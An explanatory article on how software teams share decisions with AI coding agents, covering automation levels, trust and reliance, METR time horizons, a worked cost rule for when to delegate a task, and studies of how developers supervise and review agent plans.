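# Sharing decisions between people and AI agents in software teams: delegation, authority and trust

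## What software agents do, and what authority, trust and reliance mean

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step software work with tools such as file editing and shell commands, which are typed instructions that a computer runs directly. A person describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing code, plans the change, edits files, runs tests and proposes the result to the team. Earlier coding assistants completed a line or a function while a programmer typed, so the programmer saw every suggestion before accepting it. In *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, Alenezi (2026) reviews research on both kinds of tool and argues that, once code is easy to produce, an engineer's value lies mostly in specifying what the software should do, verifying the result and staying accountable for it.

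Handing a task to an agent also hands over many small decisions, even if nobody intends it. Decision authority is the right to settle a question or take an action without someone else's approval. Delegation means handing over a task together with a stated amount of that authority. Autonomy is how much an agent may do before it must involve a person. A team can get the division of authority wrong in two opposite ways, even within the same week. It may accept the agent's work with too little checking, so that faulty code reaches customers, or it may supervise so heavily that checking takes more effort than it saves or people do it without thinking.

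### One small feature, from brief to release

In an invented example, a company sells accounting software, and its customers want to download their invoices as a spreadsheet. The product manager decides the feature is worth building and writes a one-sentence brief asking for a button on the invoices page that exports a customer's invoices as a CSV file (a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open). A developer decides to give the job to a coding agent instead of writing the code herself.

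The brief leaves many details open, such as whether the file includes cancelled invoices, whether it includes every invoice or only those that match the filter on the screen, and which date format it uses. The finished code has to do one thing or another in each case. If nobody asks, the agent decides as it writes the code, and there may be no record that it made a choice.

The agent then searches the repository, the team's shared store of code and its history, and proposes a plan to add a button, write a function that fetches the invoices and install an outside library to format the file. The team would have to keep the library up to date for years, so this is a sensible place for a check-in, a pause in which the agent consults a person about intent, design or risk. The developer accepts the library or tells the agent to manage without it.

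The agent then edits files on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code unchanged, and runs commands to install the library and test the function. Depending on its settings, it may stop for a permission prompt, a request for approval of a single action such as running a command. Choosing those settings was also a decision, perhaps made months earlier, and the tool's vendor may have made it by setting a default. Some actions are safer to approve without close checking because of their reversibility, or how fully someone can undo their effects. For example, the developer can delete a branch in a second, but she can't take back an email sent by mistake to four thousand customers during a test run.

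A test is a small program that runs the new code and compares its output with the output somebody expects. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it also decides what counts as correct. If it wrongly assumes that cancelled invoices belong in the file, it will probably write a test based on the same assumption, and the test will pass. Verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably a team can check a result, varies even within this one feature. Anyone can open the file and compare the totals. It takes more work to make certain that the function never returns another customer's invoices, and somebody has to think of checking for that in the first place.

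The agent now opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that it submits for review before they join the shared code. (One dataset that Alenezi draws on holds 456,535 pull requests opened by agents.) If the agent also writes the description, it chooses what to point out to the reviewer and what to leave for the reviewer to find in the code. A colleague then decides how closely to read the changes and whether to approve them. Everybody sees the approval decision, but probably nobody records how closely the colleague read. Merging the pull request adds the changes to the shared code. On some teams a person does this, and on others any pull request with passing tests and one approval is merged automatically.

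Deployment puts the merged code on the servers that customers use. Someone chooses when to deploy, decides whether all customers get the button at once, and watches for problems. If there are any, the team can restore the old code in minutes, but that won't recall an invoice already sent to the wrong person.

The people who worked on this would later remember making perhaps eight decisions, while the agent made dozens. Most of the agent's decisions were harmless, but the product manager would have wanted to hear about one or two of them.

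### Levels of automation, and roles for the user

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had terms for dividing work between the two long before coding agents existed. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For decisions and actions, the paper uses a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries that option out if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries the option out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports. At level 10 it decides everything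 and ignores the person.

The invoice agent sits at several levels at once:

| Function | What happens in the example | Rough level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent chooses which files to search and read | High: nobody approves the choice |
| Analysing it | The agent works out how the system stores invoices and who may see them | High: the developer sees only conclusions |
| Deciding | The agent proposes a plan and waits for a yes | 5 |
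| Acting, on the branch | The agent edits files and reports afterwards | 7 |
| Acting, on the library | The agent installs it after a permission prompt | 5 |
| Acting, on deployment | The developer does it herself | 1 |

Parasuraman and his co-authors advise choosing a level by first considering how it affects the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then considering the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. They accept high automation of the information functions where it is reliable, but are more cautious about automating high-risk decisions. Coding agents make that advice somewhat harder to apply, because the developer who approves the plan knows mainly what the agent chose to read and report. If the agent missed the file that holds the access rules, she approves a plan that doesn't reveal its main flaw. She has formal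 authority at level 5, but it may give her less control than it appears to.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for particular tasks. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and they hand tasks back and forth. A consultant lets the agent lead and provides expertise and preferences when it asks. An approver is consulted only when the agent reaches a risky step or an obstacle it cannot get past alone. An observer can read the logs and stop the agent, but has no other part in the work. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a team can run a very strong agent with its user as operator. A team can also run a weak agent with its user as observer, though this is less advisable.

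In the invoice case, the developer was a consultant at the check-in and an approver at the permission prompt. If she had switched the prompts off and gone home, she would have been an observer. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that mixed teams need both well-defined roles that follow expertise or the task (role specification) and roles that can change as the situation does (role fluidity). They also note that an AI system cannot be entirely responsible for decisions or actions. The developer can authorise the agent to pick the library, but if the library turns out to be malicious, the company will still expect a person to answer for it.

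### Trust is a belief and reliance is an act

After two months with this agent, the developer has formed a view of it, but what she does with its output may not match that view. In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In a software team, trust is a person's belief about how reliable an agent is at a given kind of work. Reliance is what the person does with that work, whether they accept, check, change or reject it.

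Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A reviewer may doubt the agent's database code and approve it anyway because eleven pull requests are waiting. Another may trust the agent completely and still read every line because company policy requires it. So a survey of how much developers trust their agent cannot show by itself whether they accept too much of its work, and a high approval rate is poor evidence of how much they trust it.

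Calibrated trust matches the agent's actual reliability on the work in question. Much of the difficulty is that reliability varies with the kind of work. Suppose an agent gets 95% of interface changes right and 70% of changes to access rules, and the team gives it equal amounts of each. A reviewer who believes it is right about 83% of the time is almost exactly correct on average, but she underestimates it on interface changes and overestimates it on access rules. She will probably check the interface changes too closely and the access rules too little. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

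The standard terms for how people rely on automation come from *Humans and Automation* by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997). Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result. An example would be a manager who turns on automatic merging to meet a quarterly target and leaves the reviewers to deal with the consequences.

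In a team with coding agents, misuse takes the form of over-reliance, which is accepting agent work that is wrong. Disuse takes the form of under-reliance, which is rejecting or redoing agent work that is right. Both terms are defined by the outcome, so a single case proves little about the person's judgment. For example, a reviewer who accepts small text changes unread from an agent that almost never gets them wrong will occasionally let a mistake through, but may still be using her time well.

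Excessive supervision is checking that takes more effort than the harm it prevents would justify, or that is so frequent that people stop paying attention. It can reflect disuse, when people check too much because they trust too little, but it can also produce misuse through habituation, the decline in attention that follows many similar, mostly harmless requests. A developer who has approved dozens of harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it. Adding another prompt might well make the team less careful in that case, even though it would look more careful.

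### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. This work is hard, and the arrangement makes people worse at it. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill of doing so. They also lose the continuous awareness of the plant's condition that manual work gave them, which they need when they have to step in. They cannot simply watch more carefully, because even motivated people cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

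Bainbridge also argues that if a computer has a job because it decides faster or better than a person, or weighs more information, the person cannot follow each decision as it happens. They can only judge at a more general level whether the results seem acceptable. This point about checking applies closely to coding agents.

In the invoice example, the agent handles the button, the file format and the routine tests, while people handle the ambiguous brief, the access rules and the overnight incident in which somebody must repair code that no person on the team wrote. Software work differs from control-room work, mostly in ways that favour the software team. A control-room operator may have only seconds to act, while a pull request can wait until tomorrow. A software team can also rerun its tests as often as it likes and reverse a bad merge. These advantages shrink when live code is failing,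 which is when Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly.

### What a time horizon tells a team

The best-known measure of how much agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For most tasks, it pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the agent, normally six times on each task, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the chance of success on that curve is 50%.

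The length of task that leading models can complete is rising fast, and on METR's original plot it had doubled every four months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November evaluations of public models. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people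 at scoring philosophical arguments.

A competent developer new to the company might need three hours for the invoice export. Suppose the team's agent has a 50% horizon of 24 hours. That is decent evidence that the agent can do work of this size, but much weaker evidence about this particular export.

The 24 hours refer to human working time, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

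A 50% horizon describes average success on tasks of that length, and an AI system's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same clustering when they reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If repeated runs had been independent, with the success rates that a standard fitted curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Something about the task other than its length accounts for a good part of the result, so a team whose agent has failed at the export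 will probably gain little from running the same request again. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, length is almost unrelated to how hard the task is for an AI system.

Half the time is also not a success rate that many teams would accept for code they cannot easily check. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula for converting the 50% horizon into the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

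$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an imaginary agent with *h* = 24 hours and *β* = 1, the 80% horizon is 24 × 1/4, or 6 hours, and the 98% horizon is 24 × 1/49, or about 29 minutes. If *β* is 0.8 and *h* is still 24 hours, these horizons drop to roughly 4.2 hours and 11 minutes.

The 11-minute figure is not reliable enough to plan around. METR (2026), in a January note by one of the measure's designers, explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its upper end separately, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. METR adds that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some work that is critical and hard to verify needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth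 automating. Even the 50% estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20.

The largest gap is probably between METR's tasks and a team's own. METR's are mostly self-contained and well specified, with results a program can score, and the human times come from people with little prior context. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring was holistic instead of automatic. In the January note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which could matter if someone wants the agent to click through the invoices page and check that the button works.

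Evidence from ordinary work points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's own capabilities index. Epoch's work is research, though, which differs from routine software tasks such as adding a button. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds the benchmark figures 33 times longer than the ones OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. These multiples are rough because he converted the benchmark figures from scores on Epoch's index instead of using METR's direct measurements. Still, METR's own caveats give reason to expect a gap in that direction. In the invoice export example, the agent lacks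 context such as whether the finance department counts a cancelled invoice as an invoice, so it will have to ask somebody or guess.

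## Choosing which work to hand to an agent

A time horizon gives a team some idea of how large a job its agent can finish, but it is less help in deciding whether to hand over a particular job. An agent that is right nine times in ten is still a poor choice for work where a customer would be the first to notice a mistake.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. The framework is a conceptual proposal from three people at Google DeepMind, and much of it concerns agents that hire other agents through online markets, but the list applies just as well to a developer with one agent and a queue of small jobs. The five characteristics that matter most here are criticality, reversibility, uncertainty, subjectivity and verifiability. The other six are complexity, duration, cost, the resources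 a task needs, the constraints on it, and contextuality, which is how much background information the task depends on and how sensitive that information is.

### Five characteristics of a task

Criticality is how important a task is and how bad the consequences are if it goes wrong. In the accounting product, the code that adds tax to an invoice is critical and the colour of the export button is not, though both may be equally easy for an agent. Reversibility is how much of the damage a team can undo. The team can undo most code changes by restoring the earlier version, but that only helps once somebody has noticed the problem. If a rounding error in the tax calculation goes unnoticed for three months, the team can correct the code in a minute, but its customers will still have three months of wrong invoices.

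Uncertainty is ambiguity about a task's inputs, surroundings or chance of success. "Add an index to this database column" has little of it, while "Find out why the invoices page is slow on Mondays" leaves nearly everything unknown, including whether the cause is in the code. Subjectivity is how much success depends on preference. For example, an error message can be accurate and still sound wrong for the product, and only the people who care about its tone can judge that. Investigation reduces uncertainty, but it can't settle a question of taste. For subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to state preferences and give feedback over several rounds.

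Teams probably misjudge verifiability more often than any other characteristic. Tomašev and colleagues place code generation among the fields where software can check the outcome automatically. That is fair for a function that converts dates from one format to another. It is less fair for the invoice export, where the tests may repeat the agent's misunderstanding about cancelled invoices. It is even less fair for a change that must never show one customer another's data, because no finite set of tests can rule out every such leak.

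"Contract-first decomposition" is a proposed remedy for work that is hard to check. The team delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until each piece matches a check the team has. This is good advice for code up to a point, but some qualities, such as whether a design will still make sense in two years, belong to the whole and can't be checked piece by piece.

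### A delegation rule, worked in minutes

These characteristics become easier to weigh against each other in a single unit. A person should hand a task over when

$$B + C + P_r R + P_m L < T + P_s L$$

On the left, *B* is the time it takes to brief the agent, *C* the time to check its work and *R* the time to repair it. *P*ᵣ is the chance that the work needs repair, and *P*ₘ the chance that a fault gets past the check. On the right, *T* is the time the person would take to do the job alone, and *P*ₛ is the chance of missing a fault in their own work. *L*, which appears on both sides, is the loss from a missed fault. The times and the loss are in minutes of people's time, so the team has to convert lost money or goodwill into minutes at a rate it can defend. The agent's running time doesn't count if the person can do something else meanwhile. Its fees do count if they are large, and the team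 can add them to the left side.

Criticality and reversibility mostly determine *L*. Uncertainty raises both of the agent's probabilities, and poor verifiability raises *C* and *P*ₘ. Subjective tasks tend to need longer briefings and more repairs.

Suppose that in Case A, a developer who knows the code could build the invoice export herself in 120 minutes. If she gives it to an agent, she needs 10 minutes to brief the agent and 25 minutes to check the result. There is a 20% chance that the result needs 60 minutes of repair, and a 5% chance that she misses a fault that takes 300 minutes to deal with. If she wrote the code herself, the chance of missing such a fault would be 3%.

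$$10 + 25 + 0.2 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 300 = 62$$

$$120 + 0.03 \times 300 = 129$$

Delegating saves her about an hour. In Case B, the job is to change the rules about who may see which invoices. Doing it herself would also take two hours, but checking the agent's work takes 90 minutes because she has to trace every route to an invoice. The chance of a missed fault is 10%, and a missed fault would lose 1,000 minutes.

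$$10 + 90 + 0.2 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 212$$

$$120 + 0.03 \times 1{,}000 = 150$$

She should write this one herself. Three quantities differ between the cases, and substituting Case A's values into Case B one at a time shows which of them changes the decision.

| Quantity | Case A | Case B | Case B with Case A's value | Delegating B pays if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 25 min | 90 min | 147 against 150: delegate | 28 min |
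| Chance of missing the agent's fault | 5% | 10% | 162 against 150: keep | 3.8% |
| Loss from a missed fault | 300 min | 1,000 min | 142 against 129: keep | 114 min |

Checking time is the only factor that could change the answer on its own. An agent whose work never needed repair would save 12 minutes, which is far too little, and halving the missed faults wouldn't be enough either. Tomašev and colleagues warn more generally that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence work can make a human the cheaper option.

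Checking Case B faster would not by itself justify delegating it. With a 25-minute check, delegation saves time on average only if the chance of a missed fault stays below 10.3%, so cutting 65 minutes of reading would have to let through almost no extra faults. The same arithmetic shows when to stop any check. If a missed fault loses 1,000 minutes, another minute of reading is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of missing one by at least a tenth of a percentage point, or a third of a point if the loss is 300 minutes. Reading beyond that is excessive supervision, even if it occasionally finds a fault.

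A quicker check that catches just as many faults would help. Suppose she spends 20 extra minutes writing down which kinds of user may see which kinds of invoice, and turns each line into an automatic test. If that cuts checking to 25 minutes and missed faults to 5%, the total is 30 + 25 + 12 + 50, or 117 minutes, and the job is worth delegating after all. This is a small-scale example of contract-first decomposition, in which she still decides who gets access and the agent writes the code.

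Very small jobs fail the test for a different reason. If a label takes three minutes to change by hand, spending two minutes briefing an agent and two checking its work takes longer. Tomašev and colleagues describe a complexity floor, below which the overhead of delegating exceeds the value of the task. A single brief covering twenty such labels may well be above that floor.

These inputs are guesses. Case A tolerates large errors, because the answer would change only if checking took more than 92 minutes. Case B is more sensitive, partly because it relies on the developer's estimate of how often she makes mistakes she doesn't notice. If she would miss a fault in her own access rules 10% of the time instead of 3%, doing the job alone would take 220 minutes on average, slightly longer than using the agent.

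### Reliability depends on the kind of work

An agent's overall success rate is a poor guide to its chance of completing a particular task, because success rates vary widely by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish, without human intervention, the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

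A gap that wide can reverse a decision. Take Case A again with a loss of 600 minutes, and suppose the developer's check catches four faults in five. If the agent fails 21% of the time, delegating costs about 70 minutes against 138 for doing the work by hand. If it fails 75% of the time, delegating costs 161. Somebody who averaged the two rates to 52% would arrive at 116 minutes and hand over both kinds of work, one of them wrongly. (This treats every unsuccessful run as a hidden fault. That is too harsh on the agent, since one that visibly gets stuck costs time but fools nobody.)

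Agents are also less likely to complete longer tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices could both explain the rise. If a hypothetical agent always succeeds at 60% of well-suited tasks and 10% of badly suited ones, raising the well-suited share from 26% to 72% lifts its overall success from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agent. The models did improve on METR's tests over those months, so task selection probably doesn't explain all of the rise at OpenAI. A team whose success rate is climbing should still ask whether the agent has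 improved or the team is choosing more suitable tasks, because only a better agent justifies handing over harder work.

A person may also have to step in during tasks that the agent completes successfully. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. Those interventions belong on the left side of the rule, but they are easy to forget when the task ends well.

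For an ordinary product team, useful categories of work might be interface changes, database queries, access rules and repairs to flaky tests. The categories should reflect what makes the agent fail and what makes its failures hard to see. Sorting by length alone would group the invoice export with the access rules, since both take two hours.

### The work that delegation creates

The rule has one term each for briefing, checking and repair, as though each happened once. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. The developers thought aloud as they worked, then each drew a diagram of how they had supervised the task. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which has five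 stages (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn), and ended with seven stages.

In Plan, the developer sets goals, limits and criteria for success, often revising them several times with the agent's help. Sheridan's supervisor had to translate the plan into commands as a separate step, but a coding agent can take the written plan as its instruction. While the agent runs, the developer alternates between following its work (Monitor) and doing something else (Wait). While waiting, one participant planned the next job and another watched YouTube. In Review, the developer compares the finished work with what they wanted. If something is wrong, they either correct the agent with another prompt (Teach) or repair the code directly (Manual Fix), then return to Review. An optional last stage, Update Assets, is for recording lessons in instruction files or project documents that the agent will use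 next time.

The loop through Teach increases the expected repair time because repairs can themselves need repair. If 20% of first attempts need repair, and 20% of repairs need another, the expected number of rounds is 0.2/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25, and the repair term in Case A rises only from 12 minutes to 15. If both rates are 60%, the expected number of rounds is 1.5, and the term rises from 36 minutes to 90. Even this may be optimistic, since Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis suggests that an agent that has failed at a task is likely to fail at it again. The developer benefits from deciding in advance how many rounds to allow before she takes over.

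Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from the summer of 2026. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 relevant excerpts, of which 366 concerned Review and only 40 concerned Manual Fix. These counts measure what people discuss online, which is only a rough guide to how they spend their time. Developers in the threads described the same trade-offs as the rule. Some kept small edits because explaining them took longer than making them, and one found it less tiring to write the code by hand than to keep prompting for the same correction. Others put more effort into the plan so that they could review less later, or turned a repeated instruction into an automatic check. Such extra work looks wasteful on a single task, but if half an hour spent on an instruction file saves five minutes of briefing per task, the time is recovered after six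 tasks.

The framework describes supervision but does not show which way of supervising works best, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They observed only short tasks, and they introduced Sheridan's stages before the participants drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the drawings. The Reddit threads were the ones where a language model found the most discussion of supervision, so they probably over-represent people who supervise with some care.

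### How much autonomy developers would accept

Developers consider more than cost when choosing what to delegate. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They placed the written answers of 448 people, covering 1,535 developer-task pairs, on a five-level scale. At level 1, AI has no part in the task. At level 2 it makes suggestions, and at level 3 it produces work that takes effect only after the developer approves it. At level 4 it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and at level 5 it acts with minimal human involvement.

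The median answer was level 3, with 74% of answers at or below it, 10% at level 4 and 16% at level 5. So most of these developers would let an agent write the code, and most wanted to keep the final say.

The odds of accepting a higher level were 1.67 times as great for testing, review and security work as for writing code, and people often saw AI as an extra safeguard in that work. Relative to writing code, the odds were 0.42 times as great for design and planning, and 0.33 times as great for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning. This fits the characteristics in *Intelligent AI Delegation* fairly well. A generated test is easy to inspect and delete, while one participant said of planning that "misalignment here can derail entire projects".

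Developers' feelings about the work also had modest effects. Those who felt more responsible for a task were less likely to let AI produce it at all, and those who identified more with a task were less likely to give up the final decision. Heavy mental demands made people more willing to let AI decide without their approval, which should worry a team lead somewhat. Overwork does favour delegation, because it makes a developer's time more valuable relative to a customer's loss, but in Case B her time would have to become almost nine times as valuable to change the answer.

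In the main model, the kind of task, developers' feelings about it and their measured traits together explained about 7% of the variation. Allowing for stable differences between people raised this to 49%. Two colleagues may therefore handle the same job in opposite ways, each believing the job requires it. If they wrote down their estimates for the rule, they could at least see whether they disagree about the agent, the loss or how long checking takes.

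The survey measures what people would accept, which is not evidence of what would go well. The respondents all work for one company that is enthusiastic about AI. Choudhuri and colleagues discarded 412 respondents whose written answers had too little content to classify. Three language models classified the answers by majority vote, and two researchers who recoded a sample got results that closely matched the models' classifications.

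### Reasons to keep work that the rule leaves out

A formula about one task leaves out some of what the Microsoft developers wanted to protect, most clearly learning. Suppose a new developer would need four hours for the invoice export and would miss faults as often as her experienced colleague. Giving it to her instead of the agent takes 187 minutes more. But she may learn how the system stores invoices, and in a year she will be the one checking an agent's changes to it. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend keeping a share of entry-level work as practice for this reason, since the tasks that are easiest to delegate are often the ones on which people learn to judge the rest. The survey did not test this interpretation, but it is plausible. People who already have the skill may also lose it if they stop using it.

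Experienced people also benefit from maintaining their understanding of the code. One developer in Park and colleagues' threads regularly rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". The rule treats checking time as fixed, but it depends on how well the checker knows the code, and that knowledge comes partly from writing it. If a team delegates every change to a module, each one may take longer to check than the last. Doing a job by hand now and then can save enough review time later to make up for the extra time it takes.

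The value of ownership is harder to measure. Some of the Microsoft developers wanted to keep coding because they enjoyed it, even where they accepted that AI could do the job. Others didn't want their names on work they had not shaped. Enjoyment matters to the employer too, because people who take pride in software tend to look after it, and replacing a developer who leaves costs far more than the 67 minutes that delegation saves in Case A. It seems reasonable to let people keep some work they care about, provided that they are open about the reason and don't invent doubts about the agent to justify it.

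The rule also omits a point in the agent's favour. It compares delegating with doing the job oneself, but for many jobs the real alternative is that nobody does them. The accounting team may have spent two years wanting a small tool to find duplicate customer records, without a free afternoon to build it. For work like that, the right side of the rule should be the tool's value to the team, and delegation is worthwhile when the briefing, checking, repairs and expected loss add up to less than that.

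## Agreeing on a plan and deciding when the agent should ask

Once the developer has decided to delegate the invoice export, a misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the agent writes any code. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a plan mode for this purpose, in which the agent reads the code and drafts a plan but changes nothing until a person approves it. No plan covers everything, so the agent also needs a way to decide during the work whether to continue on its best guess or stop and ask.

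### Reviewing a plan, step by step

The agent's first draft lists the files it will change, and how. It can look complete while depending on several guesses. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, describe a planning tool that brings the guesses into the open. Each plan lists what is out of scope and which code, documents and outside systems the agent couldn't reach. It also gives the evidence for each assumption, which may be a file in the repository, a named outside source, a test that the agent will run later, or nothing at all. If the repository doesn't support an assumption, the plan must either link it to a later test or describe what happens if it is false. For the invoice export, the list might look like this:

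| Assumption | Evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The file follows the filter on the screen | The existing customer export works this way | Customers get invoices they didn't ask for |
| The file leaves out cancelled invoices | None | Totals won't match the customer's accounts |
| The server can write 50,000 rows within 30 seconds | The agent will test it | The export has to run in the background |

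The developer edits the plan. The assumption about cancelled invoices is unsupported, so she asks the finance department and corrects it. She also sets acceptance criteria, which are conditions that the finished work either meets or doesn't. The agent can test "The file never contains another customer's invoices", and in WAYPOINT the plan includes the command to run and the expected result. "The button is easy to find" needs a person's judgment, and the agent is not allowed to mark it as met.

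The agent revises the plan, and she checks the new version, since a correction in one place can contradict something elsewhere. They repeat this until she authorises the work. In WAYPOINT, the agent starts coding only after she explicitly accepts the plan, but any assumption she hasn't rejected counts as accepted. Felder and his co-authors chose this to spare people a long series of confirmations that they would approve without reading. But no one can tell from the plan whether she agreed with an assumption or never read it.

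### What closer review gained and what it cost

Felder and colleagues tested the tool with 16 developers, 14 of whom had five years' professional experience or less. Each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager whose code none of them knew. One feature was a trash folder for deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange a list by hand. Each developer planned one feature with WAYPOINT and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, with the order balanced across developers. They stopped when they accepted a plan and never saw the resulting code. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without human help.

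Review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average with WAYPOINT and 8.2 minutes with ordinary plan mode, including the time the agents spent revising. Developers started 21 revision rounds with each tool, but they raised 83 points with WAYPOINT and 54 with ordinary plan mode. With WAYPOINT, they asked for tests or other evidence more often (20 times against 6) and corrected or added required behaviour more often (15 times against 7), but asked for changes to the plan's presentation less often. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer raised no points.

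Developers felt more in control with WAYPOINT (4.13 out of 5, against 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone. Fifteen of the 16 said they better understood what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz after each session did not differ significantly. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the codebase instead of the plan, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, the study can't rule out that developers became more willing to let the agent proceed without understanding its plan any better, which could lead to over-reliance.

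All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, as did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. These results therefore provide no evidence that planning made either feature more likely to work. The tests did not cover the user interface, so one implementation from ordinary plan mode passed them all even though the agent had written only the server code and none of the planned web and mobile changes.

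Once the developers' own requests were in an accepted plan, the agents carried out 31 of 33 with WAYPOINT and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode, which is a more revealing comparison. Six of the seven requests missed in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivery in small steps. These numbers are small, and the two sets contained different kinds of requests. WAYPOINT also changes the coding stage by requiring the agent to attach evidence to each criterion it marks as met, so closer review may not explain the whole difference. Implementation with WAYPOINT also took longer (21.7 minutes against 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 against $3.29).

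Suppose all 9.8 extra minutes of review were the developer's own time, which is an overestimate. If a misunderstanding takes 60 minutes to fix, the closer review makes up for the extra time only if it lowers the chance of a misunderstanding by at least 16 percentage points, which is a lot to expect for a small feature. If the misunderstanding would take 1,000 minutes to fix, as in the access-rules example, one percentage point is enough. The participants' preferences were consistent with this. Fourteen of the 16 said WAYPOINT made them more confident about large or risky changes, while one said he would use the faster ordinary mode for a small bug fix.

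### Plans that people approve without reading

Felder and his co-authors had designed the tool after interviewing 10 people who work with coding agents. Six of them described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight past them. One read a page at most before accepting. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the code anyway. That can be a sensible use of time, and one of the skimmers later read the resulting code line by line. But another thought that reading a section he had skipped would have saved him 30 minutes during deployment.

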